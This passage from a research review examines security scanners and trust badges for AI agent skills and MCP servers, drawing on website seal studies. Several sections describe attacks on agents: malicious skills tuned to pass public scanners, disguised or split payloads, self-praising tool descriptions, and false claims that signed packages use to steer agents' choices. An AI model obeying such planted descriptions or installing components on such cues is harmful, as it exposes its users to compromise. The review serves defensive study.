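The base rate matters as much as the choice of scanner. A skill that skill-vetter has cleared in a registry like the one Koi described is more likely to be malicious than an unscanned skill in the population where 16 in 10,000 are malicious. The figures in the skill-vetter column are also probably optimistic, because most of the malicious skills in that test were constructed rather than found in registries.

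These rates are also per skill, not per installation. According to Xiong and Zhang, the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47 per cent of all downloads. The typical installation is safer than the table suggests if malicious skills are rarer among popular ones, but more dangerous if attackers manage to promote theirs.

### Why "99% of our labelled components are harmless" means little

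When few components are harmful, almost any label looks accurate. If 1 per cent of a registry is harmful, an issuer that awarded its label by tossing a coin could truthfully advertise that about 99 per cent of the components it labelled are harmless.

A clean result from a very weak scanner is hardly more informative than a coin toss. When given only each skill's main instruction file on the full benchmark that Wang and colleagues assembled, SkillSpector caught 3.3 per cent of the malicious skills and Cisco's scanner caught 6.4 per cent, both with very few false alarms. If 1 per cent of skills were malicious, a scanner that caught 3.3 per cent of them and raised no false alarms would increase the share of harmless skills from 99.00 per cent before scanning to 99.03 per cent among those that passed.

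*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes this effect in software that monitors computers for break-ins, and calls it "the base-rate fallacy in reverse". When break-ins are rare enough, the absence of an alarm almost always means that there was no break-in, however few break-ins the software can detect. The advertised 99 per cent is informative only if users also know the same percentage for unlabelled components, or the share of known harmful components that received the label.

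### False alarms

When few components are harmful, a clean result looks reliable and a warning looks unreliable. A hypothetical registry has 65,000 components, about as many as ClawHub had in mid-2026, and 1 per cent of them are harmful. Its scanner flags 90 per cent of the harmful components (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones (its specificity).

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
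|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 585 | 3,218 | 3,803 |
| Clean | 65 | 61,132 | 61,197 |
| Total | 650 | 64,350 | 65,000 |

The scanner is right about 585 of the 3,803 components it flags, a precision of about 15 per cent. Its clean results are still valuable, because they lower the chance that a component is harmful from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. To make half of its flags correct at the same sensitivity, the developers would have to raise specificity from 95 to 99.1 per cent.

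Axelsson's own, harsher example assumed a site that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. If a detector caught 70 per cent of those 20 records and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless ones, 58 per cent of its alarms would be correct. At one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be correct, even if the detector caught every break-in record. He thought staff would soon learn to ignore such alarms, and a registry's users have the same reason to click past warnings.

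Specialists commonly neglect the base rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists this among ten recurring errors in security research, and 77 per cent of the researchers who responded to its survey agreed that it occurs frequently in their field.

False alarms also tend to affect particular kinds of component. *SkillsMetric* (2026) describes a scan that flagged 2,414 of 138,133 skills based on their main instruction files. Most of the highest-scoring flagged skills that the researchers inspected were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners, which contain dangerous-looking commands because of what they do. Even careful developers of such tools may struggle to earn a clean label.

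Higher precision is possible, though. The detector in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious, a precision of 65 per cent. Of the confirmed skills, 262 were in three registries that already advertised security checks, including ClawHub and skills.sh, and nobody had reported them before. This shows that some risk remains despite these labels, but its size cannot be determined without a count of the malicious skills that the existing checks had stopped.

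### Several clean results are not independent evidence

The effects of several clean results can be multiplied only if the scanners make their mistakes independently. If the three ClawHub scanners did, their multipliers would combine to 0.48 × 0.82 × 0.89, or 0.35, and only 18 per cent of the skills cleared by all three would deserve a flag. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers put the actual figure at 24 per cent, about the same as after a clean result from the AI-based scanner alone, because the other two caught very few of the skills it had missed.

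An evaluator combining the results of two scanners must measure the second only on components that the first cleared. Suppose each scanner misses 20 per cent of harmful components. If their misses are independent, 4 per cent of harmful components get past both, but if they miss exactly the same ones, 20 per cent do, because the second scan catches nothing new.

Scanners often miss the same threats because they inspect the same files or use similar reasoning. Yang, Ying and colleagues found that skill-vetter and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard had each dismissed malicious instructions in skills about 90 times because the folder held no code to carry them out. A user who consulted both would have received two clean results based on the same mistaken assumption. Koc and colleagues raise a related concern about ClawHub, where SkillSpector and ClawScan both rely on language models, so agreement between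 them may come from that shared method.

*Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four scanners' results for one skill. The skill turns text into voice messages and includes an access token, which works like a password, in a command. Snyk rated this a high-severity risk and advised blocking the skill. SkillSpector passed it but flagged missing user warnings, and Socket and Gen passed it without mentioning the token. None of the three passes is evidence that anyone examined the token and found it safe.

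The same team compared reports from those four scanners on 386 skills. Every type of threat that Socket reported for a skill was also reported by at least one other scanner for that skill. Socket may do better on skills that registries had removed before the team collected its sample, and the comparison did not measure whether the scanners' reports were correct. Still, Gao and colleagues conclude that the number of scanners that agree cannot establish that a skill is safe.

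### What happens when a pass becomes the price of entry

Evaluators measure a scanner's sensitivity on attacks that already exist. Once a registry requires components to pass a scan before publication, attackers have a reason to write new attacks that the scanner will miss. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* therefore advises researchers to assume an opponent who studies the specific system to find its weaknesses. More than half of the 30 leading papers it reviewed made assumptions about attackers that were at least partly inadequate.

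Attackers can privately test malicious skills against any scanner whose source code is public. Yang, Ying and colleagues analysed four such scanners used by the marketplaces, and an attacker can run the same code until a skill passes. AI-based scanners can also give different results on different runs, so repeated attempts can succeed by chance. If a scanner caught a given attack nine times in ten and each attempt were independent, an attacker who submitted ten slightly altered copies would have a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a scanner may recognise some attacks every time, but a registry that measures accuracy on single submissions will overestimate its protection.

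A scanner might catch 95 per cent of crude attacks and 20 per cent of disguised ones. If 80 of every 100 attacks are crude, its average sensitivity is 80 per cent. If every attacker starts disguising their attacks, the same scanner's sensitivity falls to 20 per cent, and 80 of every 100 attacks get through instead of 20.

Known disguises include presenting a malicious download as a setup step and hiding harmful code in an image. Attackers can also split an attack across several skills, each of which passes on its own. Per-component labels are a poor defence against this, because each label can be accurate even when the skills are harmful in combination.

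Edelman argues that a label can survive for years after losing its value if some users are slow to notice, because the honest early members give it a reputation that later, worse applicants can exploit. His data on TRUSTe, a seal for websites, fit this account.

### When an imperfect scan is still worth having

Most attackers may not try to disguise their malicious skills. The strongest evidence that simple scanning helps is the ClawHavoc campaign, which accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills that Koi first found. A single rule that caught every skill in that campaign, without false alarms, would have cut the malicious share of the registry from 12 per cent to 0.24 per cent.

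Copying is also common outside that campaign. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes attackers who republish the same malicious skill under new names and upload many at a time. When Yang, Ying and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of 703 malicious skills found in public registries, 193 remained. Benchmarks without duplicates measure how many different attacks a scanner recognises, so they can understate how many malicious listings it would remove.

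Scanners do not reliably catch even obvious attacks. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), Cisco's scanner flagged only 10 of 65 malicious skills. It caught nine of the 58 that reviewers considered overt and one of the seven that were harder to spot.

Whether a scan reduces harm overall also depends on what users do with the label. Suppose that a registry blocks everything the scanner flags, that users pick at random from what remains, and that every harmful installation does equal damage. Before the scan, the number of harmful installations is all installations × the base rate. Afterwards it is the new number of installations × the residual risk. The two are equal when installations have grown by the ratio of the base rate to the residual risk. Substituting Bayes' rule gives:

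**break-even growth = (1 − base rate) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)**

If the label makes users install more than this, the scan and label together cause more harmful installations than they prevent. Edelman's condition reappears here, because the formula allows no growth in installations when a scanner's sensitivity and specificity add up to only 100 per cent.

In the hypothetical registry of 65,000 components, installations could grow by about 840 per cent before harm rose. Xiong and Zhang's figures give much lower limits if every skill that deserved a flag is counted as harmful: 67 per cent for the AI-based scanner, 13 per cent for static analysis and 8 per cent for VirusTotal. Misplaced trust in a good scanner would therefore have to increase installations a great deal before harm rose, but with a weak scanner a modest increase would be enough.

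These limits are too generous because they assume that users choose components at random, whereas careful users may already avoid unknown publishers. Suppose that only 0.2 per cent of the components they install are harmful, compared with 1 per cent of the whole registry, and that the label persuades them to choose freely among everything the scanner has cleared. The hypothetical scanner leaves a residual risk of 0.106 per cent, so they could install only 88 per cent more components before their expected harm exceeded its original level. If the label also led them to give components wider permissions, and each harmful installation did twice the damage, they would be worse off even without installing more.

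The model counts only harm. Additional installations also give users useful tools, and some users would accept a little more risk to get them. A registry can keep most of the benefit of scanning, without the extra trust a badge creates, by blocking what its scanner flags and showing no badge on the rest.

How much a label increases use is the least certain part. In June 2026, 78 per cent of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment, according to Xiong and Zhang, so the scan result is often the only outside assessment a user sees. For website seals, Edelman cites one company that reported more registrations after displaying a seal, and research in which online shops with seals charged higher prices without losing customers. Neither provides a figure that applies to agent components. A registry could measure the effect by showing its labels to a random share of users, a method Edelman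 describes for website seals.

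## How do people read a security label?

People tend to think a security label promises more than the check behind it supports. The clearest evidence concerns the padlock in web browsers, which most people misunderstood. There is less direct evidence on agent components. One small study recorded which MCP servers people chose and how they explained their choices, but it did not compare different badges. Many of the conclusions below therefore apply findings about websites and connected devices to agent components. Agents also choose components themselves, and the experiments on how they respond to labels are larger and better controlled than the study of people choosing MCP servers.

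### A narrow check read as a general guarantee

The padlock that browsers showed beside a web address meant that the connection to the site was encrypted and authenticated, not that the site's owner was honest. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022) surveyed 1,880 people online for *It builds trust with the customers* and found that 89 per cent had misconceptions about the icon. Researchers writing for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that some people took the padlock to mean that a site was "trustworthy" or "genuine". Most phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, also use encrypted connections, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

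People can misunderstand a label without relying on it. In the padlock survey, only 23 to 44 per cent of respondents mentioned the icon when judging whether a site was trustworthy. The survey is strong evidence that people misunderstand the padlock, but it does not show how often that misunderstanding led anyone to a harmful site.

Website seals cause a similar misunderstanding. In research by Portz and colleagues from 2000, more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that the organisation behind a seal approved of the company's business practices (cited in Lins, Greulich and colleagues, *Why So Skeptical?*, 2024).

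A user who takes "Pass" to mean that a skill will behave well makes the same mistake, though the wording probably matters. "Scanned" names the check, which a padlock icon does not. "Safe" is worse because it ordinarily means a general guarantee. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) reports that its researchers submitted a test MCP server to three online catalogues, with a README saying that the server simulated malicious behaviour. All three accepted it, and one, Glama, labelled it "safe to use". The suspicious function did nothing harmful, so the label was arguably right about the code as submitted. But the researchers could have put any harmful action in that function, and nothing suggests that anyone had read the README before Glama displayed the label.

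### What makes people doubt a seal

People can also lose faith in a label. Lins and colleagues tested what happens when people learn something bad about a seal or its issuer. They showed 757 US online shoppers the website of a fictional cloud storage service with an invented seal called "Trusted Cloud". They then randomly assigned most participants to read one of four versions of a magazine article, which described the seal as reliable or unreliable and its issuer as credible or not. A control group read no article.

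People who read bad news about the seal, its issuer or both were more sceptical than people who read only good news. Which article people read had a moderate effect, explaining about 9 per cent of the variation in how much they disbelieved the seal and about 7 per cent in how much they mistrusted its issuer. Doubts about the issuer also made people doubt the seal. People who read that the seal was reliable but the issuer was not credible rated the seal about as unreliable as did people who read bad news about both.

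Sceptical participants also thought less of the storage service. In the statistical model, people who were one standard deviation higher in mistrust of the issuer were 0.29 standard deviations higher in mistrust of the service, other things being equal. The same difference in disbelief in the seal went with feeling 0.25 standard deviations less protected. These links are correlations, because the researchers randomised the article, not the beliefs.

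Every group saw the seal, so the experiment cannot show whether the seal raised trust. It also doesn't show how many people would have noticed the seal on their own, because the researchers made anyone who missed it look again. Lins and colleagues argue that earlier experiments probably overstated how effective seals are, because they often used famous seals and introduced them favourably.

If the result carries over to registries, a discredited label could harm honest publishers too. A user who hears that malicious skills have passed a registry's scans may wonder why a publisher displays that registry's badge.

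### What people infer from a missing label

When good items usually carry a badge, users may assume that an item without one is worse. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues found that the people who paid attention to the padlock said its absence would deter them from a purchase. The purchase was hypothetical and these people were a minority, so the finding is weak evidence about behaviour. Still, it suggests that small publishers' harmless but unlabelled plugins might look suspicious next to others marked "Anthropic Verified".

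When only bad items carry warnings, people may assume that everything else has been cleared. Misinformation researchers call this the "implied truth" effect. When a website puts warnings on some false headlines, readers become more inclined to believe the false headlines without warnings. That the effect extends to agent components is an inference from news, but registries and agent platforms create the same conditions. For example, on Anthropic's Enterprise plans, a skill without a warning banner may never have been scanned.

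It is reasonable to place some extra trust in unmarked items if the issuer has checked all of them, but a mistake to extend that trust to items nobody checked. In the hypothetical registry of 65,000 components, about 0.11 per cent of those without a warning are harmful if the scanner checks everything, and about 0.57 per cent if it checks only half. In the second case, users who assumed that every component had been scanned would underestimate their risk by a factor of about five.

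### Riskier behaviour after reassurance

False reassurance is the trust that a label creates beyond what its evidence supports. It does harm if it leads people to install more components, inspect them less or give them wider permissions.

*Beyond the Protocol* offers the most direct evidence on agent components. It asked 20 people, mostly developers, researchers, students or security specialists, to choose servers for a travel-planning agent from a mock catalogue of 13 MCP servers. Four of the servers were malicious. Participants were not told this, and 15 of the 20 chose at least one malicious server.

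This was roughly what chance would produce. Participants chose about three servers each, and a random pick of three from the 13 would include at least one malicious server 71 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because some servers suited the task better than others, but it gives no sign that participants were avoiding malicious servers. One participant said they focused more on what the servers did. When the researchers told participants that four of the servers were malicious, one participant identified all four and eight identified none.

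In interviews afterwards, at least 14 of the 20 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and security assurances from a platform could increase their trust and make them less vigilant. Sixteen thought platforms should act as security gatekeepers. However, people are poor judges of what influences them, and the study did not compare participants who saw badges with participants who did not, so it does not show how many bad choices a badge would add.

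Developers generally judge software packages by reputation rather than by reviewing code, as *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) notes, so a badge could influence their choices. But this does not show that reassurance makes people take more risks. A registry that tested its labels on a random share of users would need to record which permissions they granted and whether they opened the code, as well as how much they installed.

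### Warnings that users stop reading

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. In the MCP study, nine participants said they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses. Five said they habitually let the agent run without asking for confirmation. One participant described checking the first couple of times and then deciding to "just approve everything by default". The researchers note that an agent may call dozens of tools within minutes, whereas ordinary software asks for security decisions much less often.

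These are self-reports from a small group, and they concern prompts that interrupt people's work. A registry's warning appears when someone is choosing a component, so people may take longer to start ignoring it. But ClawScan rated 38 per cent of ClawHub's skills "suspicious" in mid-2026, so a user who looked at ten skills at random would have seen about four warnings, nearly all on skills that nobody had shown to be malicious.

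### Do people look at the details behind a label?

Labels for connected devices, such as smart thermostats and home cameras, provide the best evidence on how much detail to show. Emami-Naeini (2019) interviewed people who had bought such devices. Those who had looked for security information before buying said it was difficult or impossible to find. Participants ranked privacy and security among the most important factors after features and price, and almost all found a prototype label useful. Being asked about privacy and security probably made both seem more important to them than they do in a shop.

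How much buyers care about security also depends on the product. *Security Update Labels* (2019) describes a survey of 200 people, who considered security and privacy important for a home camera or a smart thermostat but not for a smart toothbrush. The paper's own study found a similar pattern. Users of agent components may likewise think more carefully about a skill that handles their email than about one that converts units, although both could run with the same access.

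One response is a layered label, which puts the most important facts in front of the buyer and the rest behind a link. *Ask the Experts* (2020) presents one. The researchers asked experts how critical each piece of information was for conveying risk, then used the answers to decide what should go on the package and what on a web page that buyers reach through a link or QR code. They also interviewed 15 device owners about how well they understood the resulting label.

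*Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023) describes two later, larger surveys. One asked 1,371 people how the facts on a label affected their view of a device's risk and their willingness to buy it. The other tested how five security and privacy factors on a label affected the purchasing behaviour of 180 people, and found that they would pay a substantial premium for devices with better practices.

*Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?* tested whether people open the second layer of a label, the details behind its QR code. Participants saw labels for three fictitious smart thermostats. The simplest version had only a QR code and the US Cyber Trust Mark, a government-backed security badge. Two other versions also printed some of the details on the label. Participants strongly preferred the fuller labels, and most correctly answered questions using the information on them.

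Few people scanned the QR code. Participants found scanning inconvenient, and some worried that it might itself be a security risk. Explaining the code's purpose helped them understand it but did little to get them to scan it. Intending to scan the code may not lead people to do it either. In a preliminary round with 60 people, 27 said that they would scan the code or had done so.

The test shows that information behind a link reaches few people. It does not prove that fuller labels lead to better purchases, since people can answer more questions about facts that are printed on the label. *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers* (Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini, 2024) recommends printing the most relevant security and privacy facts beside the QR code. If people browsing a registry behave like the shoppers in the test, few will open the audit page linked from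 a "Pass" label.

There is less evidence for choosing between a single badge and a graded scale. *A Lemon by Any Other Label* reviews three kinds of security label for connected devices: binary labels, which a product either has or lacks; graded labels, which place it on a scale; and descriptive labels, which list facts about it. The review found too little research to determine what makes a label effective. It recommends limiting complexity, which is compatible with the thermostat results, despite an apparent conflict, if a label prints a few important facts and links to the rest.

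A graded label can also mislead if users mistake what the scale measures. ClawHub's "Low" refers to how much power a component has, but users could easily take it to mean that the component is unlikely to be malicious, though it is a guess that they do.

App stores use descriptive privacy labels, which list the data that a developer says an app collects. Since December 2020, Apple has required them on all new and updated iOS apps. They do not report the result of a security test, so they are more like a skill's list of permissions than a "Pass". Findings about how well people understand privacy labels would apply mainly to permission lists.

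### Do disclaimers correct the first impression?

A disclaimer such as OpenClaw's warning about clean scans can only work if people read it and then act on it.

The seal experiment suggests that people respond to explanations they have read. A short article changed how participants saw the seal and its issuer. But the researchers had told participants to read the article carefully. The company that recruited them had also screened out 322 of 1,252 people for rushing or failing attention checks, and people who rush are the least likely to read a disclaimer.

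The browser padlock is a discouraging precedent because most people misunderstood it, even though browsers had shown it since the 1990s and users could click on it for details about the connection. Google eventually replaced the icon in Chrome with a neutral symbol for site settings. The thermostat study is also discouraging because an explanation improved people's understanding but barely changed their behaviour.

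None of these studies compared a badge alone with a badge that had a disclaimer directly beneath it. But they suggest that a misleading word is hard to correct with an explanation elsewhere, so an issuer would do better to choose a narrower word.

### How agents respond to labels

An agent may choose a component without its user ever seeing the label. Experiments show that agents respond strongly to endorsements they see. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock online shop in which three AI models each chose one of eight products. Badges, positions, prices and ratings were assigned at random to isolate the effect of each badge. The table shows what would happen to a product that a model would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time.

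| Model | With a "Sponsored" badge | With an "Overall Pick" badge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

The "Overall Pick" endorsement doubled the product's chances with one model and quadrupled them with another. These models date from 2025, and the endorsement is for quality rather than security, so a "Verified" badge might have a larger or smaller effect.

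Agents also respond to publishers' praise of their own tools. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tools to choose from. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description increased how often the models chose it by about 43 percentage points. An endorsement alone, such as "Vouched for by well-known software architects", produced an increase of 24 points in one model and 7 in the other, where the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A checkable specification worked about as well as a single superlative. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description led models to use it up to ten times as often. A publisher who writes "security reviewed" in a description might therefore gain some of the benefit of a real badge.

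Agents rarely look for the evidence. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested three models in 1,920 trials by asking them to install research software. Most copies of the software came with evidence about its origin, such as a signature, a signed record of how it was built or a list of its parts. The models opened some of this evidence before deciding in only nine trials, all with Claude Sonnet 5. They never ran a command to verify it, so a forged signature worked as well as a genuine one. Requiring approval for each command did not help, although a script, not a person, approved every request.

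Three more capable models did no better in a smaller test. They opened the evidence before installing in one of 194 trials. In all these trials, the agents were asked to install a particular project, so the results do not show whether they would check more carefully when comparing several. The agents also had to find the files containing the evidence, whereas a registry can show them a badge directly.

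Agents can also read a narrow check as a general guarantee. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had agents choose between two software packages. The publisher of one had added a false claim to its own description, such as that the rival package was no longer being developed. Without any defence, the agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 test cases. When that package also carried a valid digital signature, the agent chose it in 69. A signature proves who published a package but not that its description is true. Yet in half of its replies, the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the false claim.

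An endorsement can also carry over from one component to another. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would install something harmful after a skill produced a reassuring security review. Agents rarely installed it without the review, but four of the five models did so in the large majority of trials when the review was present.

Disclaimers work inconsistently on agents. In Wang's earlier, exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label reduced the share of agents choosing a heavily promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models. A general warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners affected only one of the five. Using the model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Louck and colleagues compared several ways of handling the false claims about rival packages. They also ran each method on 353 pairs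 of real packages to see how often it changed an honest choice.

| What the registry did | False claims that still worked | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that each description came from its publisher | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warned that nobody had verified the descriptions | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Marked the suspect sentence as unverified and told the agent not to base its choice on it | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
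| Deleted the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |

Naming the source of a claim made no difference. The agent repeated that the publisher had made the claim, then reasoned as if it were true. A specific warning attached to the suspect sentence worked far better than a general one, but in the three cases where the false claim still succeeded, the agent mistook the warning for an official one about the honest package.

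## Did security seals on websites mark safer sites?

Research published between 2009 and 2019 gives little reason to think that a seal from an outside company marked a safer website. Sites with the best-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, and sites with security seals had much the same security practices as similar sites without them. These seals are the closest precedent for a "scanned" badge on an AI agent component, because the issuer ran some check, often an automated one, and visitors saw only a small picture. The web and the issuers have changed since, so the percentages are historical, but some of the causes of these results could also affect agent registries.

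### TRUSTe and BBBOnLine

Edelman examined about half a million of the most visited websites, using popularity data from a large US internet provider. He noted which sites held a privacy seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine, the two best-known issuers, and how a company called SiteAdvisor had rated each site. SiteAdvisor tested websites automatically. It entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived, and it used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check them for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

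| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman attributes TRUSTe's result to adverse selection, meaning that worse applicants tend to seek a label that is easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments of their practices. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it evaluated them in detail.

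TRUSTe's members still did worse, but by less, when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms and controlled for traffic and type of web address. His published coefficients imply that roughly 7 per cent of these sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 5 per cent of those without it. He ran this comparison to check whether members had scored badly only because their sites were elaborate, which gave SiteAdvisor more to test.

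The good result for BBBOnLine is less certain than the bad one for TRUSTe. Three of BBBOnLine's 287 members were untrustworthy. If they had been no better than other sites, about seven would have been, and chance could explain a difference that small. None of Edelman's regression estimates for BBBOnLine was statistically significant.

Edelman predicted that later, worse applicants would exploit the early members' reputation. To test this, he found old TRUSTe membership lists in the Internet Archive and looked up SiteAdvisor's ratings for the sites on them. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8 per cent of the 1,467 members in January 2000 were, and 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4 per cent, apparently because it covers all members, not just those on the list of popular sites.

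The trend fits his prediction but is weaker evidence than the main comparison. With only 28 members, a count of zero means little. Edelman also had to judge every site by its later behaviour, because nobody had tested it at the time. Any dishonest site that closed before SiteAdvisor existed would be missing from the earlier years' counts, so some of the apparent decline may come from the method.

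### TRUSTe's reply

In September 2006, TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of the study. It said that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification, and that every site had to change its policies, practices or pages before receiving the seal. It also argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating sites untrustworthy, while its own programme erred towards treating them as trustworthy.

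Edelman had named four untrustworthy members, including Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent. TRUSTe said that two were no longer in the programme, and that a third had never been certified but was on the public list because of a database error. The fourth, a maker of tracking software, kept its seal but would have to submit its software to a new review.

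These points do little to explain the difference. Removing all four sites from the count would still leave 46 of 920 members, or 5 per cent, untrustworthy. A rejection rate of 12 per cent does not show that the accepted sites were better than sites that never applied. If SiteAdvisor's ratings were too harsh, they were presumably too harsh for sites without the seal as well, so this would explain the difference only if the ratings were wrong more often for TRUSTe's members.

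The seal's limited scope gave TRUSTe a better defence. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and the handling of personal information, but did not limit the software a site offered or the amount of email it sent. SiteAdvisor penalised both, so a site could follow every TRUSTe rule and still get a bad rating. Edelman replies that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice, so SiteAdvisor's tests are closer to what they care about. SiteAdvisor's ratings are a fair test of whether the seal helped users find safe sites, but they cannot show that TRUSTe misapplied its own standard.

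Edelman cites an earlier study in which LaRose and Rifon scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so a comparison that does not depend on its ratings is useful.

### Security seals and similar sites without them

A security seal is supposed to mean that a security company has scanned a site and found no flaws that an attacker could exploit. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues identified 8,302 websites with seals from ten providers, mostly from Norton or McAfee. They matched 2,238 of these sites with a site that had no seal, was in the same category and was within ten places in a popularity ranking.

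They then checked both groups for nine visible signs of good or bad security practice. Two protective measures appeared on none of the sites, and four others showed no significant difference between the groups. Sites with seals more often kept cookies out of reach of malicious scripts (42 per cent against 30). Sites without seals more often protected their forms against forged requests (12 per cent against 6) and slightly more often stopped other sites from embedding their pages. Overall, neither group looked more careful than the other.

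Good habits are only a rough guide to whether a site can be broken into, so the researchers asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to test them by hand. Nine agreed. The researchers spent at most one working day on each and found severe flaws in seven. In three of the four online shops among them, they could order goods or services at prices they chose themselves. Six of the nine sites had easily found flaws that the seal provider had missed. Another certified shop returned a database error when the researchers wrote to ask for permission, because it mishandled the apostrophe in the word "don't".

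Nine volunteers out of 1,000 may not resemble the rest, and the researchers did not test any sites without seals in this way. The result shows that sites with seals can have severe flaws, but not whether such flaws are more or less common than on sites without seals.

### What the scans missed

To test the scans, Van Goethem and colleagues built an online shop with twelve known flaws and bought seals or free trials from eight of the ten providers. The best scan found five of the eleven flaws that its provider claimed to test for. Two providers found nothing, because their tools listed open network ports and looked for certain files but did not test the shop's own pages. Of the four providers that said they checked for malware, two missed a malicious program on the site that most antivirus engines recognised, and a third found it only after receiving direct access to the server.

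Together, the eight providers found eight of the twelve flaws, so a shop displaying all eight seals could still have had the other four. Better tools would have helped only a little, since three popular commercial web application scanners each found five or six of eleven flaws.

Shops that accept payment cards face a more formal system. The major card companies set up a council that publishes security rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and approves the companies that scan shops for compliance. A shop must pass a scan every quarter to keep its account with its bank. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) tested this system with BuggyCart, a working shop with 35 planted flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and the rules required the shop to fix 26 of the 29 before certification.

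The researchers used six scanning services, four of which the council had approved. After each scan, they fixed only what the service required, repeating this until it certified the shop.

| Scanning service | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share a scanning system | Yes | 17 | 18 |
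| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None reported that the shop sent sensitive information unencrypted. None detected the two login forms through which an attacker could send commands to the database, although the shop's traffic records suggest that the scanners had tried to find such flaws. These flaws are hard to detect from outside, and looking harder for them can produce false alarms. Scanner 2 wrongly reported the shop's currency menu as a database flaw, and the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to pass.

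They then tested 1,203 real shops with a lighter tool, which ran only 17 checks to avoid disrupting live sites. Of these shops, 86 per cent had at least one violation serious enough to rule out certification. This figure overstates the danger, because the most common violation, found at 63 per cent of shops, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them. Problems that the researchers rated as high severity affected at most 28 per cent of shops.

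Rahaman and colleagues also assumed that the shops had passed their scans, because banks require it, but did not confirm this for each shop. The violations could be due to inadequate scans or to banks failing to check the reports. The study also had no group of uncertified shops for comparison, so the 86 per cent does not show whether certification made shops any safer.

### What happened when a site failed

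Shops sometimes received certificates even when scanners found flaws. For example, all six payment-card services detected that BuggyCart's database was open to the internet, but only two required a fix. Five of the six broke the council's scanning guidelines by letting through flaws that should have meant automatic failure.

TRUSTe rarely revoked a seal. Edelman cites a report of two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In its reply to Edelman, TRUSTe said that user complaints had led to severe sanctions, and named one company it had publicly expelled. But in a comment below the reply, Carolyn Hodge, writing on TRUSTe's behalf, acknowledged that some companies had left the programme because Edelman had pointed them out.

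Security seal providers usually scanned sites daily or weekly. When a scan found a flaw, many gave the site a few days to fix it before removing the seal. Van Goethem and colleagues could determine the length of this grace period for seven providers. Three allowed no time, and the longest period was seven days. With weekly scans and a seven-day grace period, a site could keep its seal for two weeks after a detectable flaw appeared.

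If the site still had the flaw when the grace period ended, seven of the ten providers replaced the seal with an invisible image, so the site looked to visitors like one that had never bought a seal. Two other providers left the seal in place and changed only the status page behind it, which a visitor had to click to see. Norton's seal stayed visible even when its scan had found vulnerabilities. No provider displayed a sign that a site had failed.

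Van Goethem and colleagues checked the seals on all 8,302 sites every day for two months. On 333 sites, the seal disappeared or reappeared at least once, and on 189 it was invisible throughout. Some of these sites may have let their contracts expire rather than failed a scan, but visitors could not tell which had happened.

### Who paid for the checks

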